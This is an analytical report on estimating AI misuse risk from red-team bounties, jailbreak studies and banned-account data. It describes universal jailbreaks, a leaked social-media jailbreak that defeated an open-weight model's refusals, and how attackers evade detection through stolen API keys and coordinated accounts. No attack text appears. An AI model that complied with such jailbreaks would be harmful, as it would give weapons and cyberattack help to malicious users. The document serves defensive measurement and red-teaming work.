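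Any of these changes would put the assistant over the threshold. If five attackers in 100 are more persistent than the experts thought, the added harm rises by 57%, and the developer could not have learned about those attackers from any red-team result.

The 50 extra attempts double the answer because nobody would have made them without the assistant. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, which rules out this possibility. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) accounts for it by estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much harm they do. The estimates come from a Delphi study (a structured survey of experts) and from language models playing the part of experts.

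The red team's result also matters a great deal, since halving the evasion time roughly quadruples the added harm. But if the other inputs are fixed, that result can only move the estimate between zero and $172.5 million. Errors in the number of attempts and the damage per success have no such limit, and they multiply. If both inputs are three times too low, the estimate is nine times too low.

The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out if the developer calculates the share of the unguarded assistant's added harm that the safeguards prevent. In the example that share is 90%, and it falls only to 87% if the five attackers persist for longer. Red-team effort is therefore better evidence for comparing two sets of safeguards than for showing that a product meets an absolute threshold.

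Real estimates of harm can be very uncertain. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also multiply attempts, success and harm to model cyberattacks. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's figure for 2024, which covers only losses reported to it, was $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate. The model's other parameters are illustrative guesses. For biological attacks, they consider the evidence too thin to support any figure, which is awkward because developers built some of their strongest safeguards against biological weapons.

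Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Their model does at least show which guesses a release decision depends on.

### Can volunteers' hours stand for an attacker's?

Anthropic has published data on red-team effort from several bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a bounty for filters that block harmful prompts and answers. They trained the filters on examples a language model wrote from a list of rules. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked.

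Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's on a checklist of details. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. The tested system was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't directly apply to a product usable in practice.

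Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' working time from usage logs, since nobody had timed them. They divided the logs into slots of equal length and counted each slot in which a participant sent a query as working time. They chose the slot length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If participants overstated their hours, the estimate is too high.

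Active participants in the bounty spent about 26 hours each on average. An attempt in the safety case takes more than two weeks and could take months. The bounty therefore doesn't show what one determined person could find in 500 hours, unless 500 hours from one person are equivalent to 25 hours from each of 20 people.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a later bounty in which participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking an improved system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. It was an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

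If everyone finds vulnerabilities at the same constant rate, the best estimate of the average time needed is the full 1,736 hours, because it has to include the time of those who found nothing. Someone working full-time for 16 weeks, or 640 hours, would then have about a 31% chance of finding one. But perhaps a few talented people need about 30 hours and everyone else would never succeed. With only one discovery, we can't tell which explanation is right. Clymer and colleagues avoid pooling by drawing a separate curve for each red-teamer, but they still need red-teamers who persist as long as real attackers would.

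Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, has some evidence against a constant rate. In a public demo in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If successes were equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two would be less than 1%. Participants may have learned as they went, but Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which could have attracted more effort.

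The demo also shows why total hours are a poor measure of one attacker's effort. The total includes every participant's time, but the two-person team that found the universal jailbreak needed at most a week.

In some ways volunteers have an easier task than malicious attackers. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system worked and which of their answers had passed, whereas a novice attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic didn't update the classifiers in response to attacks during the demo, but in real use it could, and it could also investigate users who kept triggering them.

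But volunteers have less reason to persist. The first bounty paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour, and participants had little incentive to extract more than half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Bounties can also miss the best attackers. No participant found a universal jailbreak for one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

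The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the goal. According to Davies, it took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer can't use the time measured for one kind of request to estimate the time for another.

The hours that experienced volunteers spend on a jailbreak are a plausible lower bound on the time a novice working alone would need, provided that enough of the volunteers keep trying. That figure can be far too high for a novice who copies an expert's jailbreak.

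### When a jailbreak becomes public

The uplift model treats attempts as independent, but they aren't independent when attackers copy each other's jailbreaks. If an expert posts a universal jailbreak, the evasion time *E*(r) falls almost to zero for novices too, and their chance of success rises from p_post to p_pre.

Suppose that a share *k* of the attackers in the example have such a jailbreak. The harm added per year, in millions of dollars, is

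17.5 × (1 − k) + 172.5 × k.

If 10% have it, the added harm is $33 million, nearly twice the original figure, even though the average evasion time falls by only about 10%. The safety case claims that red-teamers are more competent than novices on average, but that isn't enough unless they can also find whatever novices could copy or buy. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, with a budget for buying jailbreaks on black markets.

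A 10% chance that the jailbreak reaches every attacker for a whole year also gives an expected harm of $33 million. But this average doesn't show that the expected harm is $172.5 million in a year when that happens and $17.5 million in a year when it doesn't.

Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden leak that makes the safeguards useless. Attempts start at random times and progress at the rate expected with safeguards until the leak, then continue from the same point at the rate expected without them. Because attempts take months, the risk climbs gradually, and with their settings it crosses the threshold after three months. The hypothetical developer needs one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access, so it responds in time.

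The developer has more time if the added harm starts further below the threshold. Suppose the added harm in the example rises evenly from $17.5 million to $172.5 million over 16 weeks. It would pass a threshold of $100 million after about eight and a half weeks, but a threshold of $20 million in less than two days. The simulation assumes that the leak doesn't encourage more people to try. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

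FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in May 2026. The model refused every direct harmful request. The testers then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, before V4-Pro was released. Without modification, it succeeded on 100% of requests, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

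FAR.AI estimates that this attack takes about 15 minutes of effort. That is negligible compared with an attempt lasting weeks, so p_post would be almost equal to p_pre. The developer would also have had no grace period, since attackers could use the jailbreak from the day of release. Because the model is open-weight, the developer could not promise to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, as the safety case requires.

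Closed models can have universal jailbreaks too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks found none on that model. Developers can ask the public to report such jailbreaks. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited people who had found universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or forums to report them.

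### What a jailbroken answer is worth

The most successful reports in Anthropic's first bounty mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than answers from an unguarded model.

To connect these results to real harm, they model a project in which every one of *N* steps must succeed. With an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the guarded model, they assume that attackers get a detailed answer for 60% of steps, which works 95% of the time, and a partial answer for the rest, which works 50% of the time. The average chance of success per step is

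0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

The chance of completing 50 steps is then 7.7% with the unguarded model and about 0.0002% with the guarded one, roughly 36,000 times lower. (Sharma and colleagues give a median reduction of about 100,000 times.)

The size of this reduction depends on attackers never getting a second try. If they can repeat each failed step once, with the same chance of success, they complete the project 88% of the time with the unguarded model and 6.6% with the guarded one, so the safeguards reduce the success rate by a factor of 13. Sharma and colleagues offer their model of the project only as an illustration, and note that real attackers could probably recover from some errors by asking further questions.

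Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. If every jailbreak had such a large effect, a developer could reasonably discount the harm from successful attacks.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the May 2026 study of 28 jailbreaks, found much smaller accuracy losses in more capable models. On five sets of biology questions, the average jailbreak lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 33.1%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7% when it could reason at length. An attacker would also choose a better jailbreak than average. The strongest got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

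The losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning, and reached 40% in a preliminary test of the model working as an agent. Most of the other jailbreaks didn't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. The questions were also harmless and multiple-choice, so the loss on real weapons work may differ. The study recommends that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

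In the invented example, a leaked jailbreak that didn't reduce the capability available to attackers would raise the added harm from $17.5 million to $172.5 million a year. If attackers' chance of success fell by 7.7%, the added harm would be about $158 million. Even if it fell by 40%, the assistant would still add about $97 million, more than five times as much as before the leak.

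## Accounts banned by Anthropic as a sample of real attackers

Clymer and colleagues' safety case relies on experts to estimate how many attackers there are and how long each keeps trying. Developers also have records of the attackers they catch. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It rated 33% of the accounts from the first six months as medium risk or higher, and 56% of those from the next six months.

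Ratings like these may be inaccurate as the attacker shares in the transport formula, because the attackers Anthropic catches may differ from those it misses, and the ratings depend on more than the type of attacker.

### How Anthropic chose and rated the accounts

Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators found the accounts. Guru and colleagues kept the banned accounts with enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, with a median of 16 techniques per account. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to write malware. Only 54 accounts had used it for lateral movement, or spreading through a network after breaking in.

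Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

- threat (up to 35 points), for clear malicious intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection;
- vulnerability (up to 35), for how much the model could contribute to the harm and how easily the interface allows automation;
- impact (up to 30), for actual or potential consequences.

Claude graded technical skill from each account's prompts and use of tools. Guru and colleagues added the parts of each score instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still score high. They acknowledge that the scores therefore don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

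Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches, covers 793 of these actors. Fewer than 1%, or at most seven accounts, were rated high or critical, so "medium or higher" nearly always means medium. Even if the 793 were a random sample of attackers, seven accounts would be consistent with a true share from 0.4% to 1.8%. This range matters because a small group of attackers can cause most of the harm.

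### Risk ratings and attacker types

Reweighting requires a type *Z* that is a trait of the attacker, such as skill. The risk score combines such traits with features of the system and the outcome. An attacker who switches to a more capable model can get a higher score even if their own traits haven't changed, and two equally skilled attackers can get different scores because only one of them found a victim.

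The skill grade would be a better measure of attacker type, but the overall rating is a poor guide to skill. Skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation there. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the accounts stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96). A developer therefore can't assume that "medium risk" accounts match the practised attackers in the earlier example.

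The skill grade also has the weaknesses of any measure based on what people type, and it mostly measures skill at hacking. An attack success rate depends on skill at getting past a model's refusals, and someone who breaks into company networks for a living may be a novice at that.

AI help also makes hacking skill harder to judge. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases published in September, adds that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. A hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

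The study can't provide success rates either, because Guru and colleagues recorded which techniques people used Claude for but not what share of their requests it refused.

### Who gets caught

Even if Anthropic had graded exactly the right skill without error, the shares of banned accounts at each skill level could still differ from those among all attackers, because skilled attackers are probably harder to catch. Success may also affect the chance of being caught. A refused request can alert the developer, which makes failed attackers easier to catch, but a successful attack has a victim who may report it.

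Let *D* stand for whether Anthropic detects an attacker and bans the account. Leaving out the system, the diagram is

S → Z → Y, with Z → D ← Y

where *Z* is skill and *Y* is success. Anyone who studies only banned accounts sees only the attackers for whom *D* is "yes".

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people attack a system and 100 of them are experts. The developer bans 20% of the experts and 80% of the others, which is 20 experts and 720 others. Experts are 10% of the attackers but only 2.7% of those banned.

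Keeping only accounts with enough detail can instead raise the experts' share of the sample, because an expert who runs a long operation leaves more to analyse than someone who asks for a single malicious script. Suppose that 90% of the experts' banned accounts have enough detail, but only 10% of the others' do. The study would then contain 18 experts and 72 others, making experts 20% of the sample, twice their true share.

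The last column of the table shows the overall success rate the developer would get by weighting a red team's results by each set of shares. It assumes the red team found that experts succeed 60% of the time and others 5%.

| Group | Experts | Others | Share of experts | Reweighted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 100 | 900 | 10% | 10.5% |
| Banned accounts | 20 | 720 | 2.7% | 6.5% |
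| Banned accounts with enough detail | 18 | 72 | 20% | 16% |

The ratio of experts to others in the study is the true ratio multiplied by two distortions, one from detection and one from the need for detail:

1/9 × 20/80 × 90/10 = 1/4.

The distortions would cancel if experts' accounts were exactly four times as likely as the others' to have enough detail, but there is no reason to expect this. Anthropic could use its own records to estimate how much the need for detail distorts the sample. It can't work out detection rates from bans alone, because those rates also depend on how many attackers it missed.

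A sample like this is hard to interpret. In Verizon's analysis, fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, meaning that MITRE lists at most one known program that uses them. This may be because attackers mostly ask for help with well-known techniques, but a detector built around known attacks would also find mostly well-known techniques, even if people often asked about rare ones.

Success rates among banned accounts can be misleading too. Suppose a developer catches every careless attacker, but catches careful ones only when a victim reports a breach. Every careful attacker in its records will have succeeded, even if most careful attackers fail. Statisticians call detection (*D*) a collider because both skill and success affect it. Looking only at detected attackers can therefore distort the relationship between skill and success.

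The bias can also make attackers look less successful than they are. If 60 of the 100 experts succeed, the developer might catch six of those and 14 of the 40 who fail. It has still caught 20% of the experts, but only 30% of those it caught succeeded, compared with 60% of all the experts.

This sampling problem is separate from the difference in skill between the red team and the real attackers, which *S* marks. The arrows into *D* mean that the developer is more likely to see some real attackers than others. If the red team had the same mix of skills as the real attackers, the arrow from *S* would disappear, but banned accounts would still give the wrong shares. The red team's results would still need reweighting even if the developer caught every real attacker and so had the right shares.

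### Millions of bans

The 832 accounts are a tiny part of all the accounts Anthropic has banned. Anthropic reports the totals in *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the January and July 2026 updates to the latter.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
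| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The study period includes all of the second half of 2025, so the study covers fewer than one in 1,700 of the accounts Anthropic banned during the study period.

Most of the others may have nothing to do with cyberattacks. The 2026 totals cover violations of Anthropic's usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its rules about which countries it serves. The 2025 page mentioned only the usage policy, so the scope of the count may have changed. The eightfold rise in bans therefore doesn't show that the number of attackers rose eightfold. More of the bans may also have been mistakes, because the share of appeals that overturned a ban rose from about 3% to nearly 11%.

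One person or group can also run many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network that resold access to Claude through more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. About 570 networks of that size would make up all 11.4 million banned accounts.

Other attackers have no account of their own to ban. Anthropic's September report describes a hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's programs use the model, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. A count of accounts can therefore miss one operation completely and include another thousands of times.

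The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including state espionage and large-scale data theft. Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Using them to estimate the share of each type of attacker would suggest that government spies are common, whereas almost none of the accounts in Verizon's analysis rated above medium risk. The report is still good evidence of what some attackers can do, and a red team could use it to check whether its own attackers are as capable.

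The cases may also be a poor guide to who attacks Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. All but one involved only the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an illicit attempt at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Attackers may have avoided Fable and Mythos because of those models' safeguards, or Anthropic may have failed to notice some misuse of them.

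Other companies' reports don't provide usable shares. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network can contain any number of people and accounts, so this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 832 accounts or its millions of bans. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models. Each company may therefore see only part of a campaign, and adding their totals could count the same attackers twice.

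### Why the share of riskier accounts rose

The rise from 33% to 56% is too large to be chance. With about 416 accounts in each half, random variation would rarely exceed seven percentage points. But individual scores needn't have changed much, because many accounts may have been just below the line between low and medium. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would produce the whole rise.

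Attackers may have changed what they do. Guru and colleagues found that between the two halves, use of Claude rose by 8.9% for finding accounts inside a network and by 6.2% for automatically extracting data. It fell by 8.6% for phishing and by 12% for developing malware and other attack tools. They conclude that more people, including some with little skill, were using Claude during live break-ins and not only to prepare for them.

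Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also reported that attackers increasingly used AI in the last quarter of 2025. But the gains it describes were in reconnaissance, social engineering (tricking people) and malware development, which are mostly preparation. The report therefore doesn't support the claim that attackers moved to later stages of an attack.

Better models could raise the scores even if attackers asked for the same things, because the vulnerability part of the score counts what the model can contribute. Anthropic released several more capable models during the year. A switch to Claude Code is a less likely cause. Agentic coding tools earn extra points, but Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between people who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools.

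Better detection could also account for some of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. It could catch riskier attackers whom Anthropic used to miss, but it might also raise the scores of attackers Anthropic would have caught anyway. According to Verizon, Anthropic rates risk partly by the number of detection hits. A new detector that flags more of an account's messages could then raise the account's rating even if its owner behaved as before.

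Case selection could have the same effect. In another invented example, 20% of attackers are medium risk or higher throughout the year. In the first half, they are twice as likely as low-risk attackers to be included in the study, so they make up 33% of the attackers studied. In the second half, they are five times as likely, perhaps because longer sessions now leave more detail, so their share of the study rises to 56% even though their share of all attackers has not changed.

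Anthropic could do several things to separate these explanations:

| Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Attackers' behaviour | Compare the threat part of the score in both halves, using the same detectors and grading |
| More capable models | Compare accounts that used the same model in both halves |
| Better detection | Run the newer detectors on stored conversations from the first half |
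| Case selection | Compare how many banned cyber accounts had too little detail in each half, and how they differed from the rest |

None of these comparisons is perfect. For instance, attackers who stay with an old model may differ from those who switch, and the newer detectors can't find conversations Anthropic has deleted. But if the threat part rose just as much with the same model, detectors and selection rules, the case that attackers had changed would be much stronger.

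Even that wouldn't show that experts had become more common. Skill had little influence on the ranking of accounts, and Guru and colleagues say that attackers didn't need to become more skilled to shift towards riskier activities. A developer who increased the share of experts in the transport formula because of the 56% would be misreading that figure.

Later figures will be even harder to compare because Anthropic has used the study's results to update its detectors to catch more of the activity associated with high scores. A repeat of the study would therefore probably find more high-risk accounts even if attackers hadn't changed.

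Cases that a developer's own detectors didn't find could provide a check. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker also draws on break-in investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm. If attackers found in these ways also became riskier over the year, better account detection would be a less likely explanation. However, these cases are also biased, because victims are more likely to call investigators after a successful attack than after a failed one.

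## The deployment data a transported rate would need

Applying a red team's success rate to real attackers requires data on undetected attackers and on how many requests the models refused. Anthropic's study of banned accounts provides neither. Pearl and Bareinboim explain how an analyst can use selection diagrams to work out which measurements are needed from each population before collecting any data.

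### What to record

The red team and the deployment need the same eight records, kept in the same way.

| Record | Why the developer needs it | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt, including refused and abandoned ones | To know what the successes are a share of | The developer, or whoever runs an open-weight model |
| Links between one attacker's accounts | To group attempts into campaigns | The developer, and other developers if the attacker uses several services |
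| Goal | To match the test's goals and judge severity | The developer, by inference from the conversation |
| Effort (time, attempts, money) | To sort attackers by type | The developer, except for work done elsewhere |
| Knowledge of existing methods | To separate copied attacks from new ones | The developer, and researchers who follow forums |
| System version, including filters | To check that the test and deployment used the same system | The developer |
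| Account safeguards, such as bans | To know why a campaign ended | The developer |
| Success, scored by the test's judge | To give "success" one meaning | The developer, or an evaluator with the transcripts |

The share of attackers who succeed can depend heavily on which accounts belong to the same person. Suppose 20 accounts make one attempt each and one attempt succeeds. The success rate per attacker is 5% if the accounts belong to 20 people and 100% if they all belong to one.

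Anthropic has linked accounts through the content of their conversations. *Clio* (2024), which describes its tool for finding patterns in Claude use, reports that many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play and turned out to be coordinated. But strangers can also copy the same prompt. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports 6,403 messages containing jailbreak phrases, but only 2,199 distinct texts, in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection that Kaur compared with benchmarks. The collection has no user identifiers, so nobody can tell how many people sent the messages. A developer could also compare payment details and devices, and should record how confident it is in each link.

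Users' goals are also partly guesswork. *Clio* acknowledges that the tool it describes can't determine intent and could miss a harmful project that someone splits into requests to several models. It is safer to record what a person asked for separately from any guess about why.

The developer needs a dated library of published jailbreaks to recognise copied attacks. A match shows that the attacker could have copied the method. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the attacker devised it, since they may have bought it privately.

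Along with the system version, the deployment data would need to record the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method. Kaur points out that changing any of these four can change a measured rate even if the model stays the same. The data would also need to record the version of the logging software, because a fault in it can look like a change in the population, as it did in the experiments by Leest and colleagues.

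### Auditing unflagged traffic

A developer that keeps these records only for flagged conversations will introduce the same bias as the data from banned accounts. To avoid this, it can also audit a random sample of unflagged conversations and weight each audited conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Here is an invented example:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a month | 20,000 | 10,000,000 |
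| Conversations audited | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight of each | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attacks found | 1,200 | 5 |
| Successful attacks found | 60 | 3 |
| Estimated attacks | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| Estimated successes | 600 | 3,000 |

Among flagged conversations, 5% of attacks succeeded. Including unflagged conversations raises the rate to an estimated 21%, or 3,600 successes in 17,000 attacks. Three of the 12,000 audited conversations account for 83% of the estimated successes. One more successful attack in the unflagged sample would have raised the rate to 26%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 16%. The 95% interval for the number of unflagged successes is about 600 to 8,800.

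Even if the unflagged sample had shown no attacks, by the rule of three unflagged traffic could plausibly contain up to about 3,000 successful attacks, five times the number in flagged traffic.

With weights this large, the auditors' mistakes matter a great deal. If they wrongly count three in 10,000 harmless conversations as successful attacks, all three of the successes found in unflagged conversations could be false positives.

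Pinterest has used a similar design every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The sample favors posts with high risk scores, but every viewed post has some chance of selection, even if it has no score. A language model then labels the sample. When an estimate moves suspiciously, Dobi and colleagues relabel the same posts and send the most heavily weighted positives to human experts. A developer should check the three unflagged successes in the same way.

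Risk scores could also make the audit's count of attacks more precise. If the developer audited one in 50 unflagged conversations with middling scores, each attack it found there would represent 50 attacks in the estimate instead of 1,000. Attacks that get the lowest risk scores would remain just as hard to count.

Detectors may miss many of the messages they are meant to flag. Zeng and colleagues ran two detectors on 1.5 million user messages, looking for hostility, jailbreaks and harmful content, and at least one detector flagged 5% of them. The researchers then read 29 unflagged messages and found four missed cases, or 14%. If that rate held for all unflagged messages, missed cases would outnumber flagged messages by more than two to one. However, the 29 messages came from one small part of the collection, so the true share could be very different.

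Campaigns need different weights from conversations. Suppose an auditor finds one attack and then pulls up the attacker's other conversations. A campaign of 100 conversations is about 100 times as likely to turn up this way as a campaign of one, so it should get about a hundredth of the weight. Otherwise persistent attackers will look far more common than they are.

### Attackers that every detector missed

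An audit may find too few skilled attackers to estimate how many there are. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many attackers two detection systems both missed, based on the overlap between those they caught.

Suppose a classifier finds 400 attackers and a separate investigation finds 100, including 40 that the classifier also found. The classifier caught 40% of the attackers found by the investigation. If it also caught 40% of all attackers, there are 400 / 0.4 = 1,000 in total. The classifier and the investigation found 460 different attackers between them, so both missed about 540.

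With *n*₁ and *n*₂ attackers on the two lists and *m* on both, the estimate is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, corrects for small counts.

The method assumes that an attacker's chance of being caught by one system doesn't depend on whether the other caught them. Related detectors violate this assumption. If 500 attackers are careless and 500 are careful, and two classifiers each catch 80% of the careless and 10% of the careful, each classifier finds 450 attackers. The two lists share 325 attackers, so the formula gives a total of 623 instead of 1,000. The developer would think that 48 had escaped both classifiers, when 425 had. Separate estimates for careless and careful attackers would be correct on average, but the developer would have to know which attackers were careless.

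If the developer can limit how closely the detectors are related, it can report a range. The number of attackers that both missed is

φ × (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both,

where φ is the odds ratio, a measure of how strongly the two detectors' catches are related. It is 1 if they are unrelated and about 9 in this example. A developer who could say only that φ is between 1 and 10 should report that between 48 and 480 attackers escaped.

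False positives also distort the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about a computer-checked proof, gives a simple case in which one list is complete and correct but half the entries on the other are false. The estimate is then twice the true number.

Both problems affect Zeng and colleagues' data. Their list of hostile phrases flagged 31,755 messages, OpenAI's moderation tool labeled 16,484 as harassment, and 3,240 were flagged by both. From these counts, the formula would estimate that about 161,500 messages mistreated the assistant. But Zeng and colleagues estimate that only 0.9% of all messages in the data, or roughly 13,500, did so. The two detectors measured different things, and most of their flags were false.

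Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log, in a test where the true number was known. After the software that relayed the logs was interrupted, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs when the estimate included a separate record of what the agents had changed. With only the two activity logs, it did so in 10 of the 277 runs.

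The method can also fail without warning. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost slightly more of the actions that the separate record couldn't capture. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before.

Two classifiers that read the same conversations are like the two activity logs. Reports from victims would be more independent, but they mostly cover attacks that succeeded. The developer would also have to match each report to the right account, and wrong matches would distort the overlap.

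### Bounds for missing attackers

Some types of attacker will probably be absent from the red team whatever the developer does. If they make up a share ε of real attackers and the rest succeed at a rate *r*, the overall rate *R* must satisfy

(1 − ε)r ≤ R ≤ (1 − ε)r + ε.

The upper bound assumes that the missing types always succeed, as in the Claude Code example, and the lower bound assumes that they never do. With ε = 10% and r = 4%, the overall rate is between 3.6% and 13.6%. The range is ten percentage points wide for any value of r.

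Assumptions about the missing attacker types can narrow the range. If those attackers succeed at least as often as casual attackers (2%) but no more often than experts (60%), the range shrinks to 3.8–9.6%. A developer should also publish the wider range so that readers can see how much the assumption narrows it.

The same bounds apply to campaigns with unknown outcomes, such as those whose records the developer has deleted. The bounds also require a value for ε. If ε could be anywhere up to 20%, the range becomes 3.2–23.2%. None of these ranges limits the expected harm, since the missing attackers may do much more damage per success.

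### How much could hidden skill matter?

Even when the test includes every type of attacker, real attackers of a given type may be more or less skilled than the red-teamers who represent them. A sensitivity analysis shows how large this difference would have to be to change a decision.

In the invented reweighting example, casual, practised and expert attackers succeeded 2%, 20% and 60% of the time, and the rate for the deployment was 4.2%. Suppose hidden skill could multiply or divide the odds of success within each type by some factor. A 20% chance means odds of 0.25, so doubling the odds gives 0.5, or a 33% chance.

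| Largest change in the odds | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Factor of 2 | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Factor of 3 | 1.6% | 9.9% |

If the developer would delay the release at a success rate of 8%, its decision to go ahead is safe unless hidden skill multiplies the odds of success by more than about 2.3. The data can't rule this out. The measured odds are about 12 times as high for practised attackers as for casual ones, and six times as high for experts as for practised attackers, so a hidden factor of 2.3 within one of these broad types wouldn't be surprising. This developer should therefore be cautious about relying on the 4.2% figure.

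### Testing a forecast for each type

OpenAI has compared forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour with real use. A developer could do the same for attacks:

1. Before release, fix the definitions of the attacker types, the audit plan, the rules for unusable records, and the judge's version and instructions.
2. Publish a forecast of each type's share and success rate, with intervals.
3. After release, carry out the audit and run the same judge on the red team's transcripts and the real ones.
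4. Ask human experts to label a random sample from each set, to check whether the judge's error rates differ.
5. Compare every share and rate with its forecast, and with the simple forecast that nothing would change.

A developer may not want attackers to know which of them it expects to succeed. It could publish a cryptographic hash of its forecast first and release the forecast later. The hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text.

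An accurate overall forecast isn't enough, because errors can cancel. Suppose the developer expects experts to be 1% of attackers and to succeed 60% of the time, but they turn out to be 2% and succeed 30% of the time. If the extra experts replace casual attackers and everything else is as expected, the overall rate is still 4.2%. Both parts of the expert forecast were wrong by a factor of two, and such errors may not cancel in the next forecast.

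Freezing the judge prevents a change in the judge from looking like a change in the attackers, but it doesn't ensure that the judge is accurate on real attackers' transcripts. Dobi and colleagues estimate their labeller's error rates on samples drawn the same way as the main sample. Applied to attacks, this method would reveal judge errors that are common in real traffic but rare in the red team's transcripts.

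The rule for handling unusable records can change the result. Theodoro planned 300 runs of the main experiment and set 23 aside because of problems with the records. With those runs excluded, the method met the standard Theodoro had registered in advance. If they are counted as failures, the score is 269 out of 300, and the evidence no longer shows that the method meets the standard. A developer who chose the rule after seeing the outcomes could therefore pick the one that gave the result they wanted.

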